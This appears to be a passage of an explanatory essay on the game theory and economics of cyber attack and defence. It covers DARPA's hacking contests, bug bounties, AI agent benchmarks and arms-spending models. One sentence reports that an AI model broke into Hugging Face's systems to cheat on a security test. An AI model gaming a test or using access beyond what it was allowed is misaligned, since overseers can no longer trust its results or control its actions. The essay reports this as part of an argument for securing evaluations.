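Suppose b starts at 0, p is 0.1 and q is 0.5. The player then has the flaw with probability 0.1 after a round without an attack and 0.55 after a round with one.

The players can then work backwards from the last round, a method called dynamic programming. The value V of a situation s to player 1 is

V(s) = max over a₁, min over a₂ of [R(s, a₁, a₂) + the expected value of V in the next round].

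Here a₁ and a₂ are the two players' choices, and R is what player 1 gains in this round. Player 1 picks the choice with the best worst-case outcome. The calculation works backwards from the last round, after which every situation has a value of 0, and uses the values from each round to find the best choices in the round before. The calculation is simpler once a player has released a patch. The patch shows that this player already knows about the flaw, so the other player reveals nothing by attacking and should attack as soon as it has an exploit.

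In one example, player 1 gains 2 from each round in which it attacks and loses 20 from each round in which its rival attacks. The rival has a 1% chance of finding the flaw in any round, but a 90% chance of catching and reusing an exploit. Player 1 does best to patch as soon as it finds the flaw, and neither player attacks. If neither can reuse exploits, both attack until the end. If the rival patches too slowly, player 1 attacks despite the risk. Keeping both players from attacking therefore depends on both exploit reuse and fast patching. In Moore and colleagues' attack game, by contrast, at least one side always attacks.

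In another example, player 1 can patch much faster than its rival. Its best strategy is to reveal the flaw, wait two rounds while it patches its own machines, and then attack the rival's machines that are still unpatched. When Bao and colleagues shortened the game, the players became more aggressive because they had fewer later losses to consider. A commander who expects to change jobs soon might reason the same way.

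ForAllSecure's *Game Theory*, by a co-author of the model, gives a simpler version. Red has 3 computers and Blue has 10, all with the same flaw, and each computer is worth one point to whoever breaks into it. Blue gains 3 points by attacking but loses 10 if Red copies the exploit, so Blue should attack only if the chance of copying is below 30%. Red gains 10 and risks only 3, so it should attack even if Blue is certain to copy the exploit. Blue could threaten to use the exploit against an ally of Red with 10 more computers. If Red cared about its ally's computers as much as its own, a 77% chance of copying would be enough to deter it.

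Bao and colleagues then replayed the Cyber Grand Challenge as Shellphish, which had finished third by attacking and patching immediately. They estimated the players' skills from the first 15 rounds and used the model to choose Shellphish's moves after that. Shellphish's score rose from 254,452 to 268,543, enough for second place and another $250,000. In a shorter test on 11 programs over the last rounds, the model's moves raised the score on five programs and lowered it on none, partly by withdrawing patches that lost more points than they were likely to save.

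The replay kept rivals' moves fixed, so they couldn't respond to the new strategy. The contest also didn't fit the assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss, so Bao and colleagues solved it one round at a time, which tests less of the model. The original strategy was also easy to beat, since fuzyll's idle system would have outscored it by about 4,000 points. Timing still seems to have mattered more than some technical improvements. ForAllSecure reports that Shellphish would have come third with or without its advanced tool for analysing programs.

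### Paying for repair

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, gave no points for attacking rivals. AI systems examined real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a team earned 2 points for an input that proved a flaw by crashing the program, 6 for a repair, and 1 for correctly judging whether someone else's report of a flaw was valid. The points available for each fell steadily to half by the deadline.

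Teams that correctly matched a proof of a flaw with its repair earned a bonus equal to half the combined points for the two. A fast team got 2 points for only proving a flaw, and 12 for also repairing it and matching the two. Matching both to an outside report could add up to 3 more points, but a wrong match turned the whole bonus into a penalty.

The organisers multiplied the score for each piece of software by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A team lost only 6% if half its submissions were accurate, so it could still experiment, but it lost 66% if only a tenth were.

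Skill at attack still mattered, but as a way to test repairs. A repair earned points only if it stopped every crash that any team or the organisers had found for that flaw. The rules also banned fake repairs, such as deleting every instruction that frees memory to fix an error in how the program frees it.

Seven teams reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA's announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), reports that they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25 real flaws and 12 repairs in *SoK*, a later analysis by some of the organisers and competitors. By DARPA's count, all 11 repairs were in Java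 programs, and CyberScoop reported that the teams repaired none of the real flaws in C, the contest's other language.

The scoring had a large effect on the ranking. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proving flaws but finished sixth because of a bug in how it submitted patches. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points, including 171.0 for repairs and 79.6 for proofs. Theori would have come second, but it lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Second place paid $3 million and third paid $1.5 million.

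Teams again adapted to what the scoring penalised. All seven submitted proofs as soon as they had them, because duplicate proofs didn't count as inaccurate. Redundant patches did count as inaccurate, so four teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would cover every crash they knew about. Three systems could also write patches for flaws they hadn't proved, but they held these back, in one case until 30 minutes before the deadline.

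Reliability may have mattered more than the scoring, however. The systems of Team Atlanta's two closest rivals stopped working partway through the contest. A single standard tool could find about half the planted flaws, and Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system that just ran such tools reliably would have finished in the top three. The contest shows that teams will build repair systems when repair earns the most points, but it doesn't show how much better those systems are than ones built under a different scoring rule.

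Some repairs that pass automatic tests are also wrong, so a reward for passing tests will sometimes go to a faulty repair. For comparison, Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and had two people check its patches. Of 53 that passed every automatic test, 20 were faulty. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how often a faulty loop could run. Others changed what the program did in ways the tests did not detect. Among the contestants, the share of accurate patches ranged from 23% to 100%.

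### What the contest cost

DARPA contrasted the average cost of about $152 per task with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the $152 is the cost of any successful submission, including a proof or a judgment on somebody else's report. The teams spent $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on language models. The total comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws that at least one team repaired.

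The higher figure is too pessimistic because seven teams often repaired the same flaws, but neither figure includes two years of development. A bounty is also a price, so it may be far above or below what the finder spent.

DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the results. It also offered another $1.4 million for applying the technology to software that critical infrastructure relies on. The extra money was useful because the main prizes rewarded winning, and a system built to run on a large cloud budget is of little use to a volunteer with one computer. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* describes a project by Team Atlanta and the Linux Foundation to make such systems practical. Attackers can also use the parts of the released systems that find flaws and prove that those flaws can crash a program.

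### Bounties, exploit sales and repairs

Outside contests, someone who finds a flaw can report it for a bounty, sell an exploit, or be paid to help repair it. Bounties and repair fees are both protective pay. An exploit buyer pays for access to other people's systems, and that access is worth most while the flaw stays secret. Bao and colleagues note that governments are among the buyers. A high exploit price leads finders to sell flaws rather than help get them repaired, unless they care enough about the law, their reputation or the software's users.

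The finder of a flaw may also have to wait for a bounty. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 40 flaws that had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. They write that reports are often unclear or incomplete, and that exchanges between finder and company can last for months. A company that pays quickly and predictably might therefore attract some finders who would otherwise choose a higher but less certain offer.

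Their results allow a rough comparison between finding and repairing. OpenAI's Codex, running the company's o3 model, found the most flaws of any agent, succeeding in 5 of 40 tasks with up to three tries at each. The bounties for these came to $3,720, an average of $744. When Zhang, Ji and colleagues told it what the flaw was, it repaired 36 of 40, worth $14,152, an average of $393. The flaws in the two groups differ, so the lower average doesn't mean that companies pay less for a repair than for a report. But this agent earned money more reliably from repairs, provided someone else had already found the flaw.

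AI could flood maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, with poor reports because the reports cost so little to produce. The agent's 40 searches cost about $123 in model use, or $3 each. At an average bounty of $744, a person who submitted everything the agent produced would break even if one report in 240 earned a bounty. The submitter saves money by leaving the maintainers to check the reports.

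Real bounty programmes are less generous than this calculation assumes, because they may pay only the first person to report a flaw and can ban people who waste their time. But the developers of Linux and Samba have found that duplicate reports already take up maintainers' time. In an extreme example of automated duplication, Lacrosse, the system that finished last in the AI Cyber Challenge, produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before it ran out of computing resources. The contest had software to sort duplicates, but many volunteer projects have only a few people to do this.

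A penalty for inaccuracy, like the one in the AI Cyber Challenge, would help. If submitters had to pay a $50 deposit and lost it when a report proved invalid, the break-even rate in the example would rise from one report in 240 to about one in 15. However, a deposit would also deter honest beginners and people who can't afford to lose $50. Programmes could reduce this problem by waiving the deposit for anyone with a record of good reports.

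### Tests of AI agents

Developers and governments use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring, to judge how well AI agents can hack. Many benchmarks measure only attack. BountyBench has three tasks for each of 40 flaws from 25 real software systems.

In the *Detect* task, the agent has to find a flaw in the software without being told what is wrong, then write an exploit for it. The exploit normally counts if it works on the original software and fails on a version with that flaw repaired, which confirms that it used that flaw. In the *Exploit* task, the agent gets a description of the flaw and has to carry out a particular attack. In the *Patch* task, it also gets a description, and its repair has to stop a known exploit without breaking the software's other functions.

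One of the flaws let a user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, delete another organisation's project because the software didn't check who owned it. An agent fixed the flaw by adding that check to one line of code.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the agents completed within three attempts. The custom agents could only type commands, while Codex and Claude Code also had tools for editing programs.

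| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5 | 47.5 | 90 |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0 | 37.5 | 35 |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 57.5 | 87.5 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 67.5 | 60 |

These 2025 models are now far out of date, but the comparison between agents is still useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks better at defence than attack in Claude Code, but slightly better at attack in the custom agent. Such a test therefore measures the tools around a model as well as the model, and a developer that sells coding tools may improve defence more than attack without intending to.

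The *Exploit* and *Patch* scores aren't a reliable comparison of attack and defence either. Codex with o3 refused to continue 14% of the time on safety grounds, which may have lowered its *Exploit* score. Its *Patch* score may be too high, because Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested most repairs against a single exploit. They acknowledge that a repair can pass without fully removing the flaw, as the faulty patches in the AI Cyber Challenge did.

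Adding up the bounties gives serious flaws more weight than a simple success rate does. Codex with o3 repaired 90% of the flaws, but together those repairs were worth less than half the largest bounty in the set. The benchmark gives no dollar value for the *Exploit* task because the harm from an attack is harder to estimate.

More recent models do much better on such tasks. On 5 November 2026, Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and patch security bugs, ranked Wonder first with 80.4%. GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0% and cost $1.34 per test, compared with $3.66 for Wonder. The overall score combines finding and patching, so two models with the same score could differ considerably in how much they would help an attacker. Separate scores would be more useful for deciding who should have access to a model.

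Benchmarks also act as rewards, because developers compete for high scores and may train models to achieve them. CEPA, a policy institute, reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on a security test it was taking. In its rules for the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA threatened to disqualify any team that tampered with the contest's computers. That threat deters people who want the prize, but a rule that the scoring program doesn't check may have no effect on a model trained only to raise its score. Test organisers therefore have to secure the systems around the test and check how a model got its answers, as well as whether they are right.

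## Spending on attack and defence in an arms competition

What a state gains from spending more on attack or defence depends on what its rival has already spent, so a larger reward for attack changes the behaviour of both. Rival states have no organiser who can adjust these rewards, as the organisers of a hacking contest can by rewriting the scoring rules.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Even a state that only wants to be left alone may therefore frighten its neighbours. Some protection avoids this problem, as when a householder puts bars on the windows without threatening anyone next door. By contrast, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other states' coasts and cut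 off their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

Jervis starts from Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag and all eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter likes cooperation best, but one who doubts that the others will cooperate will chase the rabbit. Disarmament can fail in the same way even when every state would prefer it. A 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did. It recommended building and left out the case in which neither country built one.

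Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal its plans because it was an island. Austria had strong powers on its borders and might have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it interfered in its neighbours' affairs early.

How much states arm also depends on the offence-defence balance and on whether they can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis measures the balance partly by whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack.

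Suppose each of two states wants 10 units of arms for its own purposes, plus *k* units to offset each unit of the rival's arms that could be used for attack. If all arms can be used for attack, each state ends up with 10/(1 − *k*) units, which is 20 when *k* is 0.5 and 50 when *k* is 0.8. When *k* reaches 1, both states keep adding arms without limit. If each state can see that the other's arms are purely defensive, neither has anything to offset and both stay at 10. Jervis described four cases by combining two conditions: whether offence or defence has the advantage, and whether offensive arms can be told apart from defensive ones.

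| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | The most dangerous case: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors | States still alarm each other, but can often protect themselves without threatening others much |
| Weapons can be told apart | Aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy, but attack still pays | The safest case: peaceful states buy defensive weapons and rivals can see it |

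Huntley and Shives, in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, apply both conditions to computer networks. Some tools are easy to classify, such as programs that detect malicious software. The classification of others depends on the user's purpose. For instance, a state may break into a foreign network only to get early warning, much as it would use radar.

Concealment is a greater obstacle than dual use to telling peaceful states from aggressive ones. A state can build offensive tools almost invisibly, so other states get no reassurance when it has none and no warning when it plans to attack. This secrecy pushes cyber conflict towards the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures cannot be distinguished, even when the tools themselves are easy to tell apart.

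### Swords, fortifications and crops

Making arms also takes people away from producing other things. In *Swords or Plowshares*, Grossman and Kim (1995) modelled an economy that divides its resources between production, offensive weapons for seizing other people's property, and fortifications. They focused on a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody makes offensive weapons and all property is secure. This peace can still divert many resources from production if it depends on fortifications.

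A simpler, one-sided example shows the trade-off. A farmer has 100 days of labour and first spends *d* of them on a wall. Each remaining day produces one sack of grain. A neighbour sees the wall and then spends *a* days making weapons, each of which costs the neighbour a sack of grain not grown. The neighbour seizes a share of the farmer's crop equal to

θa / (θa + d),

where θ (theta) is the effectiveness of weapons compared with walls. The first day spent on weapons gains about θ × crop / d sacks and costs one. The neighbour therefore stays at home once d reaches θ times the crop. The table gives the farmer's best choice for three values of θ.

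| Effectiveness of weapons, θ | Days on the wall | Crop | Share seized | Sacks the farmer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 80 | none | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | none | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | half | 25 |

The farmer's property is equally secure in the first two rows, but better weapons have made the farmer 30 sacks poorer, even though no one has used them. In the last row, a wall that kept the neighbour away would take 80 days to build and leave the farmer only 20 sacks, so the farmer is better off putting up with raids.

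Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Predation and Accumulation*, extended the idea over generations, with one family producing and another preying on it. The producers tolerate raids until their property becomes so insecure that they are better off building fortifications to deter raiders. The generations that deter raids are secure, but they accumulate productive capital more slowly than the earlier generations that tolerated raids.

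### A contest over one target

Attackers and defenders often have to choose without seeing what the other has spent. Let *A* be what an attacker gains from breaking into a system, *D* what the defender loses, and *a* and *d* what each spends. In a simple contest model, the chance of a break-in is the attacker's share of total spending, a/(a + d). The attacker wants to maximise

A × a/(a + d) − a,

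and the defender wants to minimise

D × a/(a + d) + d.

One more unit of attack raises the chance of a break-in by d/(a + d)². One more unit of defence lowers it by a/(a + d)². Each side keeps spending until its last unit is worth exactly what it costs:

Ad/(a + d)² = 1 and Da/(a + d)² = 1.

Both fractions equal 1, so Ad = Da, and the two sides spend in proportion to what they have at stake. Substituting this back gives

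a = A²D/(A + D)²

d = AD²/(A + D)²

chance of a break-in = A/(A + D).

An attack-contingent reward raises A. The table shows what happens when D stays at 100.

| Attack value, A | Attack spending | Defence spending | Chance of a break-in | Defender's expected loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 36 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 75 |
| 400 | 64 | 16 | 80% | 96 |

A larger attack reward first raises defence spending and then lowers it, because an extra unit of defence becomes more valuable and then less valuable as the attack grows. Against an attack of 4, the defender's 25th unit saves only about 0.5, because there is little left to prevent. Against an attack of 25, it saves 1, which just covers its cost. Against an attack of 64, it saves 0.8, because the attacker is so far ahead that one more unit changes the odds less. Defence spending peaks where A equals D, at a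 quarter of D.

Attack spending keeps rising with the reward, but as a share of the reward it also peaks in the middle row, at 25%, compared with 16% in the other two. The defender is worse off in each successive row, including the last, where its security budget falls.

### Defence that stops attack altogether

In this contest the attacker always spends something, because a defender that expected no attack would spend nothing and so invite one. Deterrence becomes possible if the defender commits to its spending first and the attacker can see it.

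Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, use the same ratio in a model of this kind. In its simplest form, with costs and rates set to 1, the attacker has A at stake and the defender has D. If the defender spends d, the attacker spends √(Ad) − d, or nothing once d reaches A. If D is at least twice A, a defender that knows this will spend A, which prevents every attack. Otherwise it does best to spend D²/(4A) and accept some break-ins.

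| Attack value, A | Defence when both choose at once | Defence when the defender goes first | Chance of a break-in when the defender goes first | Defender's expected loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 25 | 0 | 25, down from 36 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 75, unchanged |
| 400 | 16 | 6.25 | 87.5% | 93.75, down from 96 |

The defender saves money by spending more than before against the weakest attacker. Deterring the middle attacker would cost 100 units, more than the 75 the defender expects to lose otherwise.

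The full model concerns a flaw that both sides are looking for. The defender can find it first, or repair it quickly after a break-in. Attack stops paying when

m × μ ≥ v × r / c.

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, and μ is the rate at which it repairs them after a break-in. The attacker gains v for each unit of time inside the system, r is the productivity of its search, and c is the cost of a unit of search. A defender that repairs flaws twice as fast therefore needs to find them only half as fast to deter the same attacker.

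If repair speed is fixed, deterrence is worth buying when one more unit of m costs no more than Lc/(2vr), where L is the defender's loss for each unit of time the attacker stays inside. A larger attack reward raises the amount of defence that deterrence requires and lowers the maximum price at which that defence is worth buying.

Majumdar and Chavan also show why a defender might have to settle for deterrence instead of perfect protection. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks on a system, and in each round testers have at least a 1% chance of finding any given attack that is still unblocked. If all repairs work and last, the defender can be 95% sure of having blocked every attack after 991 rounds. But if the system keeps growing, new attacks keep becoming possible. The defender will eventually block each one, though there may never be a time when all of them are blocked.

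Partial protection can lead to more attacks. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, adapted a model that the RAND Corporation used around 1951 to study weapons. In their model, an attacker makes repeated attempts, each with the same chance of success, *s*. If success is worth G and an attempt costs c, the attacker gives up once *s* falls to 1 − e^(−c/G).

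When G is 10 and c is 1, that point is an s of 9.5%. An attacker plans about 1.9 attempts when s is 75%, because an easy target takes few attempts to break into. The number peaks at 3.7 when s is 24% and drops to zero when s is 9.5%. Over the same three values of s, the overall chance of a break-in falls from 93% to 63% to zero. A manager who counted attempted attacks would wrongly conclude that lowering s from 75% to 24% had made matters worse. Comparing companies' security budgets with the attacks they suffer leads to a similar mistake.

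These thresholds apply to attackers who weigh costs against gains and can judge how good the defence is. A company can't easily show outsiders how quickly it finds flaws. A government that badly wants a particular secret may also have an A too large for anyone to match.

### Networks with several ways in

Most organisations have more than one system to guard. *Strategic Cyberwarfare* (Lillethun and Sharma, 2024) models a country that attacks another's linked systems, where getting into one opens the rest. It replaces the ratio with a rule that the side that spends more at an entrance wins there outright. Neither side recovers what it spent, as in an auction where the losers also pay their bids. Predictable spending is easy to beat, so each side chooses its amount at random within a range.

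The range depends on what Lillethun and Sharma call effective values. The attacker's effective value is its gain divided by its unit cost of attack. The defender's is its loss divided by its unit cost of defence, then by the number of separate entrances, because the defender must guard them all while the attacker needs only one.

The side with the higher effective value always spends, picking an amount at random between zero and the other side's effective value, with every amount equally likely. The other side picks from the same range, but it spends only with a probability equal to the lower effective value divided by the higher. With one entrance, unit costs of 1 and the stakes from the earlier example, the averages are as follows.

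| Attack value, A | Attack spending | Defence spending | Total | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.1 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 87.5% |

If the bigger spender always wins, total spending peaks when the two sides' effective values are equal. This peak depends on that rule, because total spending in the ratio contest kept rising, from 20 to 50 to 80. Defence spending rises and then falls under both rules, so that pattern is more trustworthy.

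Lillethun and Sharma use the peak to explain why cyber conflict has grown. Where critical infrastructure or state secrets are at risk, the defender usually has more to lose than the attacker has to gain. As attacks get cheaper, the two sides' effective values move closer together and both spend more. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against spending data. In The Debrief's *Fortune Favors the Aggressor*, Sharma adds that if a less advanced country aims to impose costs, better offensive tools help it in two ways, because its attacks succeed more often and the defender must also pay for better protection.

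When the attacker already has the higher effective value, making attack cheaper reduces total spending because the defender gives up more often. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a different model, with two states, and also argues that a greater advantage for attack can sometimes improve outcomes. In the Colgate model, however, the only improvement is the lower total spending. The defender with 100 at stake still loses 100 on average from break-ins and spending combined.

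Extra entrances raise the defender's losses. If the defender has 100 at stake and the attacker 25, a defender with one entrance loses 25 on average, counting both break-ins and spending on defence. With four entrances, the defender's effective value falls to 25, equal to the attacker's, and its average loss rises to 100. A "star" network, in which one central system opens all the others but they don't open each other, counts as only two entrances, however many systems it has. It counts as two only if whoever guards the central system cares about losses in the others.

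A patient attacker may leave some systems alone to avoid being noticed. If staff have a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in each system it uses, the intruder has a 60% chance of staying hidden if it uses 10 systems, but only a 0.6% chance if it uses 100. An attacker that goes for everything at once is therefore likely to expose itself. A defender that cares more about long-term losses than the attacker does about long-term gains can be better off facing this kind of attacker than a patient one.

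### Whether central defence helps

Private companies run many of the systems that a hostile state might attack, and each has little reason to consider the losses of others. Suppose two organisations each guard one entrance to a shared network, and each loses 50 if an attacker gets through either one. The table compares the results in the Colgate model when each organisation considers only its own loss and when one central authority decides for both.

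| | A = 10, separate | A = 10, central | A = 100, separate | A = 100, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break-in | 20% | 10% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Total defence spending | 10 | 10 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Total cost to the defenders | 30 | 20 | 93.75 | 100 |

Against the weaker attacker, central control halves the break-ins and cuts the total cost by a third. Against the stronger one, it also prevents some break-ins, but the attacker responds by doubling its spending from 12.5 to 25. The defenders then spend 18.75 more to avoid losses of 12.5.

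Lillethun and Sharma conclude that central standards suit systems with large potential losses and few entrances, and may be wasteful elsewhere. Sharma told The Debrief that blanket regulation could do more harm than good. That claim goes a little further than the model supports. In the model, a central authority can only spend more or less on the same kind of protection, whereas real regulation might close entrances or make defence cheaper, which would help against any attacker. The authority also does worse against the strong attacker only because it can't commit in advance to spending less. The model also assumes that separate organisations can coordinate when to spend, which makes the private arrangement look better than it otherwise would.

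### Agents that both attack and defend

The Colgate model gives each country one role. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) lets each agent choose both whether to attack and whether to defend, which allows four strategies. Each agent compares its results with another's and tends to copy the other's strategy if it did better, rather than calculating an equilibrium, so successful strategies spread.

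An attack on a defended agent pays if

b(1 − p) > c,

where b is the gain from success, c the cost of trying and p the chance that the defence works. Attack therefore stops paying once p exceeds 1 − c/b. If success is worth 1 and an attempt costs 0.2, defences must stop more than 80% of attempts. If an attempt costs 0.45, stopping more than 55% is enough.

Bashir and colleagues simulated a population of 100 agents that could all meet each other and a grid of 10,000 agents that each met only their four neighbours. In the first population, attackers and defenders coexisted over a wide range of costs and success rates. On the grid, agents that defended without attacking took over in many more cases. They formed clusters and did well against each other, while attackers survived only along the edges. Changes in the cost of attack, its reward and the effectiveness of defence had much larger effects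 than changes in the cost of defence or the value of what it protected.

The grid result is weak support for organising real defenders into local groups. An attacker on the grid can reach only four targets, whereas a real one can reach millions over the internet. The payoffs also favour defence, because an agent that defends receives a benefit for not being breached even if nobody attacks it, while an undefended agent that is not attacked receives nothing. Defending should therefore always beat doing nothing when there are no attacks, which is hard to reconcile with one case Bashir and colleagues report, in which agents that neither attacked nor defended took over.

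The model also captures little of the competition for resources between attack and defence. An agent that does both pays both costs, but it has no fixed budget or staff to divide, so attack can't crowd out defence as it does when both need the same engineers.

### Moving attackers to other targets

A company can make itself safer without making anyone else safer if the attacker simply switches to another company. Suppose a criminal has time to attack one of two firms. Each firm holds data worth 100 to the criminal and would lose 100 in a breach. An attempt costs the criminal 30 and has a 50% chance of success against either firm. If the criminal picks at random, each firm's expected loss is 25.

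One firm now pays 5 for protection that cuts the chance to 40%. The criminal can see this and attacks the other firm, which now expects to lose 50. The protected firm has paid 5 to save 25, but the two firms together are 5 worse off. If the second firm buys the same protection, the criminal again picks at random. Each firm then expects to lose 20 and has paid 5, so its total is 25 again. Either could now gain by spending a little more than the other.

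If an attempt costs 45 instead of 30, the first firm's protection still only moves the attack to the second firm. But once the second firm is protected too, an attempt on either is worth only 40, so the criminal gives up. The two firms have spent 10 to avoid expected losses of 50. Private defence only diverts attackers until no target is worth attacking, when it begins to deter them.

Diversion also requires the attacker to see who is well protected. Lillethun and Sharma credit the idea to Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, in whose 2016 model defenders choose first and the attacker sees their choices. Lillethun and Sharma had both sides choose at once because states usually keep their capabilities secret. Protection that a criminal can't detect in advance gives them no reason to go elsewhere, and it can't deter attacks unless attackers know that many targets have it.

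Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds that attackers choose the target with the highest expected value, which need not be the weakest. A bank that holds $1 million and has a 10% chance of being breached is a better target than a clinic that holds $100,000 and has a 60% chance. Bono argues that firms therefore spend too much on private protection, which diverts some attacks to others, and too little on sharing signs of attack, which helps everyone. Bono presents this as an economic argument that goes beyond the paper's formal model, which has a single defender.

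The formal model does help to explain why shared information might be so useful. It gives the chance of a break-in as

q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)],

where q₀ is the chance before either side invests in AI, and h is how much AI strengthens the attack. The defender invests d, s measures the quality of the information it works from, and δ is how effective its investment is. The attacker's own investment raises h and lowers δ, because attackers study the defences they meet and learn to get round them. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

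Suppose q₀ is 50% and the defender has invested enough to make δds equal 3, so the chance of a break-in is 20%. If AI doubles the strength of the attack, the chance rises to 33%. If it also halves δ, the chance rises to 44%. The chance would have been 67% without defensive investment, so the defence is still worth having. But the more defences a defender has deployed, the more an attacker gains by learning to defeat them, so part of the defender's spending encourages the attacker to spend more.

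A defender with many systems also has to spread its attention. When a fixed capacity to analyse warnings is split evenly among N systems, the effect of a first unit of attack compared with a first unit of defence is

αN / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))].

The initial strength of AI for attack is α, and the initial effectiveness of AI for defence is δ₀. The variable γ, from 0 to 1, measures how much a warning from one system helps to detect attacks on the others. If α equals δ₀s and there are 10 systems, the ratio is 10 when γ is 0, about 1.8 when γ is 0.5, and 1 when γ is 1. Full sharing of warnings cancels the attacker's advantage from having more systems to try, and a γ of 0.5 removes most of it.

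An organisation can share warnings among its own systems, but it needs others' cooperation to spot a campaign against many organisations. Each contributor bears the burden of sharing but receives only part of the benefit, so Bono expects organisations to share too little. Unlike private defences, shared detection makes all participants harder to attack, so an attacker can't escape it by moving from one participant to another. It works less well against an attack that arrives through a trusted supplier, as NotPetya did through Ukrainian tax software, because detection can then limit the damage but not stop the initial spread.

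### Does cyberspace favour attack?

How these models apply to real conflicts depends partly on whether attack or defence is cheaper online. Lohn finds that scholars lean towards attack but have reached no consensus, and collects nine arguments for each side.

The argument that attackers have the advantage rests largely on what defenders have to do. Huntley and Shives summarise Lucas Kello's list of these tasks, which includes detecting intruders, understanding very complex hardware and software, checking suppliers, and coordinating the many private owners of critical infrastructure. Other writers point out that attacks travel quickly, that distance doesn't slow them, and that victims struggle to identify the attacker. Andrew Krepinevich concludes that an attacker with the same resources as the defender will win. Huntley and Shives consider many claims that attackers have the advantage well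 reasoned but largely unsubstantiated.

Defence spending reveals little about how much defence it takes to offset an attack. In the contest example, the defender spends 16 whether attacks succeed 20% or 80% of the time. Even the ratio of defence to attack spending doesn't settle the question, because in that example it depends only on what each side has at stake. Around 2009, the American government was spending heavily to secure military networks, and Martin Libicki inferred from this that offsetting another dollar of attack took much more than a dollar of defence. The cost of attacks is also uncertain, as Lohn reports that published figures for offensive operations differ by a factor of about a million.

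Critics answer that attackers face difficulties too. Colin Gray stresses that an attacker needs detailed, current intelligence about its target, and that a society able to absorb damage and carry on may not care much about an occasional successful attack. Joseph Nye points out that people built cyberspace and can rebuild it. For instance, a computer that stored instructions and data in physically separate memory would be immune to some common kinds of attack.

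Rebecca Slayton's analysis of Stuxnet moved the argument from general features of the internet to the costs and benefits of a particular operation. It is better evidence than a list of advantages because it compares what both sides spent and what each valued. But Stuxnet is a poor guide to the cost of stealing a company's customer records, because it was an attempt to break unusual machines in a guarded plant without being noticed.

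In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, Smythe estimates that Stuxnet cost about $300 million over six years, and reports that it disabled 984 centrifuges and set Iran back by one to two years. Slayton estimated the delay at under three months, so the effect of even the best-studied attack is quite uncertain. Smythe also reports that of 272 recorded operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, only 40 seriously damaged or sabotaged a network and none killed anyone.

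The count shows that destructive attacks were rare, but they may not have been hard to carry out. It leaves out failed attempts, and states may have had the means to do damage and chosen not to. Smythe also accepts that spying and brief disruption are cheap, but gives them little weight because they exert little force. The argument depends heavily on that choice. When Chinese hackers took the personal details of 22 million people from the American government's personnel office in 2015, they achieved their aim without damaging anything.

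The two sides are therefore partly describing different activities. The evidence suggests that theft of information often favours the attacker, while lasting physical sabotage of a well-defended target is expensive and uncertain. Huntley and Shives likewise argue that the balance can be judged only for a particular setting and time, not for cyberspace as a whole.

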